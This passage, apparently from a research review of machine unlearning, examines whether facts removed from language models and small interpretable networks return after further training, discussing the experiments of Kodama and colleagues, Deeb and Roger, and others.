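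In the other experiment, the model unlearned paragraphs about two enzymes and then answered questions about them, so the wording used in unlearning differed from the wording of the test. Further training on paragraphs that kept the original sentence structure but had nonsense in place of the answers restored much more of the forgotten knowledge than training on nonsense questions in the test's format. This is consistent with unlearning having suppressed a pattern of wording that the further training repaired. However, the altered paragraphs still named one of the enzymes, and the test had only a few questions, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of wording from that of topic.

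### Relearning in a network with readable weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough that researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. Each network has two layers and learns a logical formula, for example that inputs 1 to 4 are all on or inputs 5 to 8 are all on. Each group of inputs is a clause, which stands in for a fact. Researchers can see a clause in the weights because some first-layer neurons have large positive weights for its inputs.

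They applied gradient ascent to one clause until each network stopped detecting it, while preserving detection of the others. The pattern in the weights barely changed. Its cosine distance from the original rounded to 0.000 in the neurons that detect clauses and was 0.002 in those that prevent false alarms. They then trained the networks only on examples of the other clauses. In 46% of the runs, the network again detected at least 80% of the examples of the erased clause. When clauses shared some of their inputs, 83% of the runs reached that level.

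For comparison, new networks learned from random weights to imitate the original on examples without the target clause. These networks serve much the same purpose as a retrained model. When they were then trained on the other clauses, none reached the 80% level on the target clause if the clauses had separate inputs, and 6% did if the clauses shared inputs. The new networks were also slow to learn the target clause from mixed examples that included it, so they may have been less adaptable in general, but the difference is still large.

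To see how the clause returned, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight change during recovery, $d_f$, with the line along which erasure had moved the weights. If $d_f^{\parallel}$ is the part of the recovery change that lies along that line, the parallel fraction is

$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}$$

After gradient ascent and training on unrelated clauses, it averaged at least 0.98 for the erased clause. Random changes to clauses of four to eight inputs would be expected to give about 0.3 to 0.4. They conclude that recovery mostly retraces the erasing change, rather than being a random disturbance that happens to undo a weak suppression, as rounding the weights might.

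The fraction alone doesn't establish that recovery reversed the erasure along the same path. It ignores sign, so a change that continued the erasure would score as high as one that reversed it. The inputs of a clause also play interchangeable roles, and training of any kind may move their weights up or down together. That could explain why clauses that had not been erased also scored 0.96 to 0.99. The erased clause stood out more when clauses shared inputs, scoring 0.98 against 0.77 to 0.83 for the others. Detection returned in many runs, which shows that recovery reversed the effect of erasure in them, and the fractions make a reversal along the same path plausible.

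Shared inputs also suggest why training on text about something else can bring back forgotten facts: training on one clause strengthens weights that another clause uses. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar theoretical explanation for language models after gradient ascent or NPO. Under this theory, harmless text can bring back a forgotten answer if training on it affects that answer more than the answers that replaced it. The theory covers only facts that the model learned by fine-tuning.

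### What a returning fact leaves open

If a fact returns after further training in the unlearned model but not in the control, unlearning did not completely erase it. This result is not enough to tell whether further training restored access to a single stored copy of the fact or strengthened one of several traces of it, since either would bring the fact back.

The return of forgotten facts also doesn't prove that stronger unlearning would have failed. Deeb and Roger tried stronger settings, and pretrained facts often came back even without a retain term, so the need to protect other knowledge was not the only obstacle. Applying the loss only to the year in each sentence also made no significant difference to unlearning, which is evidence against the wrong choice of tokens as a general explanation. But Peleg and colleagues report that facts unlearned with their method, JensUn++, did not return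 after training on the retain set. Yang and colleagues, who penalized new inhibiting neurons, also found less return after training on general instructions, with 13% of the forgotten answers correct compared with 33% after plain gradient difference. Guessing would get about 33% of their questions right, so that difference is weak evidence.

The results for the random birthdays and the TOFU names are especially hard to reconcile. Models learned both by fine-tuning, yet most birthdays stayed forgotten after gradient difference, while most names came back in the comparison above. The wording of the further training could matter. The name questions closely matched the wording that unlearning had suppressed, whereas the birthday models unlearned prose and then trained on multiple-choice questions. That mismatch did not prevent pretrained facts from returning, but it may have made the test too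 weak for the birthdays. Training the same models, along with a model never taught the birthdays, on prose sentences about other people's birthdays would show whether gradient difference had removed the original ones.
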